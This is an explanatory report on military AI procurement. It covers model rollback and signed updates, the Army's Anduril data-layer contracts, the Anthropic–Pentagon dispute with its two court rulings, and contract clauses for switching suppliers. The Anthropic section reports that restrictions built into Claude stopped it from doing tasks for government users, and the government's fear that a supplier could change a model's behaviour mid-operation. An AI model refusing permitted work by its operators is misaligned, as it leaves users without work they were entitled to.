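Keeping the old version of a model on each computer matters because radio links are slow. A 100-megabyte model takes more than two hours to send at 100 kilobits a second. A battalion should be able to go back to the old version without approval, even though releasing a new one requires it. Staff can then use the version number on each detection to find the symbols that the withdrawn model put on the map and recheck them.

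The update channel needs protection, since anyone who controls it can replace the software on every vehicle at once. Each update should carry a digital signature, a code that only the army's release office can produce, and computers should refuse any file without one.

### Anduril and the common data layer

An army can retrain a model in three days only if it has the model, the training images and the tools, and a supplier may own all three. A supplier may also own the data layer, which is harder to replace because every application connects to it.

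The US Army initially had suppliers compete. It hired Lockheed Martin to build a second prototype partly so that it could compare data layers, according to its *Army announces additional competitive award for Next Generation Command and Control*. In June 2026 it chose Anduril to lead work on a common data layer. Palantir and a smaller company, Raft, supply other parts, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). Lockheed still leads the work at the 25th Infantry Division but now has to install Anduril's data layer there. An Anduril manager hoped to finish that change by the end of the year, as DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* reports.

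DefenseScoop describes the choice as part of a larger contract with Anduril, worth up to $20 billion over ten years. The U.S. Army (2026) stresses that this is a ceiling and that it has not committed the money. The contract sets agreed prices and discounts in place of more than 120 separate purchasing arrangements, and the Army promises that the contract will not replace competition in future programmes. In the same announcement, Chiulli, who had signed the critical memo six months earlier, endorsed such contracts as a faster way to deliver software.

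Ceder reports that on 30 September 2026 the Army gave Anduril a further $162.8 million to keep refining the data layer, in a contract that could grow to $1.8 billion. The nine firms that won the October awards for applications include General Dynamics Mission Systems and newer companies such as Onebrief and Rune Technologies. Together they received $93.6 million, less than Anduril's initial award.

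The Army is therefore keeping the most competition among the suppliers that are easiest to replace. If one of the nine firms fails, the division loses one application. If the Army wanted to replace Anduril's data layer with one that uses a different format, it might have to rewrite two translators for each of 40 applications while soldiers were using the applications. A single data layer is the right choice technically, but it gives the supplier a strong bargaining position when prices are renegotiated. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* says that industry leaders are also gaining influence over how the government buys, tests and oversees the technology they sell.

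### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

A supplier can also disagree with an army about what its software may be used for. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude language models, began supplying the Pentagon with versions for national security work in March 2025. That autumn, the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

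On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two separate laws. The Pentagon then told its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

The government argued that it could not rely on a supplier with a say over lawful operations. In a memo, an under secretary warned that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour mid-campaign. He pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. He also said that the company had wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief on the government's side, stresses in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* the uncertainty created when the maker of essential software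 keeps control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. It said it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, or see what users typed. Its chief executive had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation abroad, and had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic considered the designation a punishment for its public statements.

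Two courts reached opposite results. In August, a federal judge in California found for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the measures unlawful retaliation and records the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge added that the Pentagon remained free to choose a different supplier.

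In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026). The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The California judge had taken a milder view of one such case, in which a health agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

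The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. The law in the California case covers sabotage by "an adversary", while the other covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that good intentions made no difference. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling leaves commercial suppliers unsure which contract terms are safe.

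Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree. The designation was still in force in November.

The California court stressed that an installed model does not change and that the Pentagon can test each new version before using it. The appeals court answered that the supplier shapes every new version and that the Pentagon cannot use systems that stay "trapped in amber". Both points are correct. An army that keeps an installed version is safe from the supplier's later decisions as long as that version remains good enough, which in a war may be a few months.

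### What a contract can secure

An army wants software that will work on any lawful mission, and it also wants suppliers to be frank about what their models do badly. A contract can ask for a list of known weaknesses separately from any limits on use, and settle the limits before anyone builds the model into a headquarters. Other clauses make it easier to leave. Each is worth little until somebody has tried it:

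| The contract secures | So that the army can | A practical test |
|---|---|---|
| Rights to images, labels and officers' corrections | Train a replacement | Another firm trains a detector from them |
| Open, documented interfaces | Add or remove applications | An outside team connects a program using only the documents |
| Replaceable models | Change supplier | Engineers swap the model in an exercise and repeat the regression tests |
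| The right to keep an installed version | Refuse a bad update | The software runs for a month with no connection to the supplier |
| Written limits on use | Learn of a refusal before a battle | Staff run planned missions through the model and count refusals |

Officers' corrections to the software's labels are an easily overlooked source of training data. Every time an officer changes "armoured vehicle" to "digger", the army gains a labelled example from the place where it is fighting. If the supplier owns those examples, a competitor has to build its system without them.

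West and colleagues want more than most current contracts require. They want defence ministries to keep the interface definitions and update tools, ban closed designs that prevent changes in the field, and require suppliers to provide tools that soldiers can use there. Some suppliers will charge more for this or decline to bid. An army has the most bargaining power while at least two suppliers are still competing, as they were for the US Army's data layer until June 2026.

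Even with good contract terms, replacing a language model is difficult because engineers wrote the old model's instructions to suit how it behaves, officers have learned its typical mistakes, and the assurance case is based on its test results. For any function that a headquarters cannot do by hand, the army should keep a second supplier's model installed and put it through the same tests, which roughly doubles the cost of testing.
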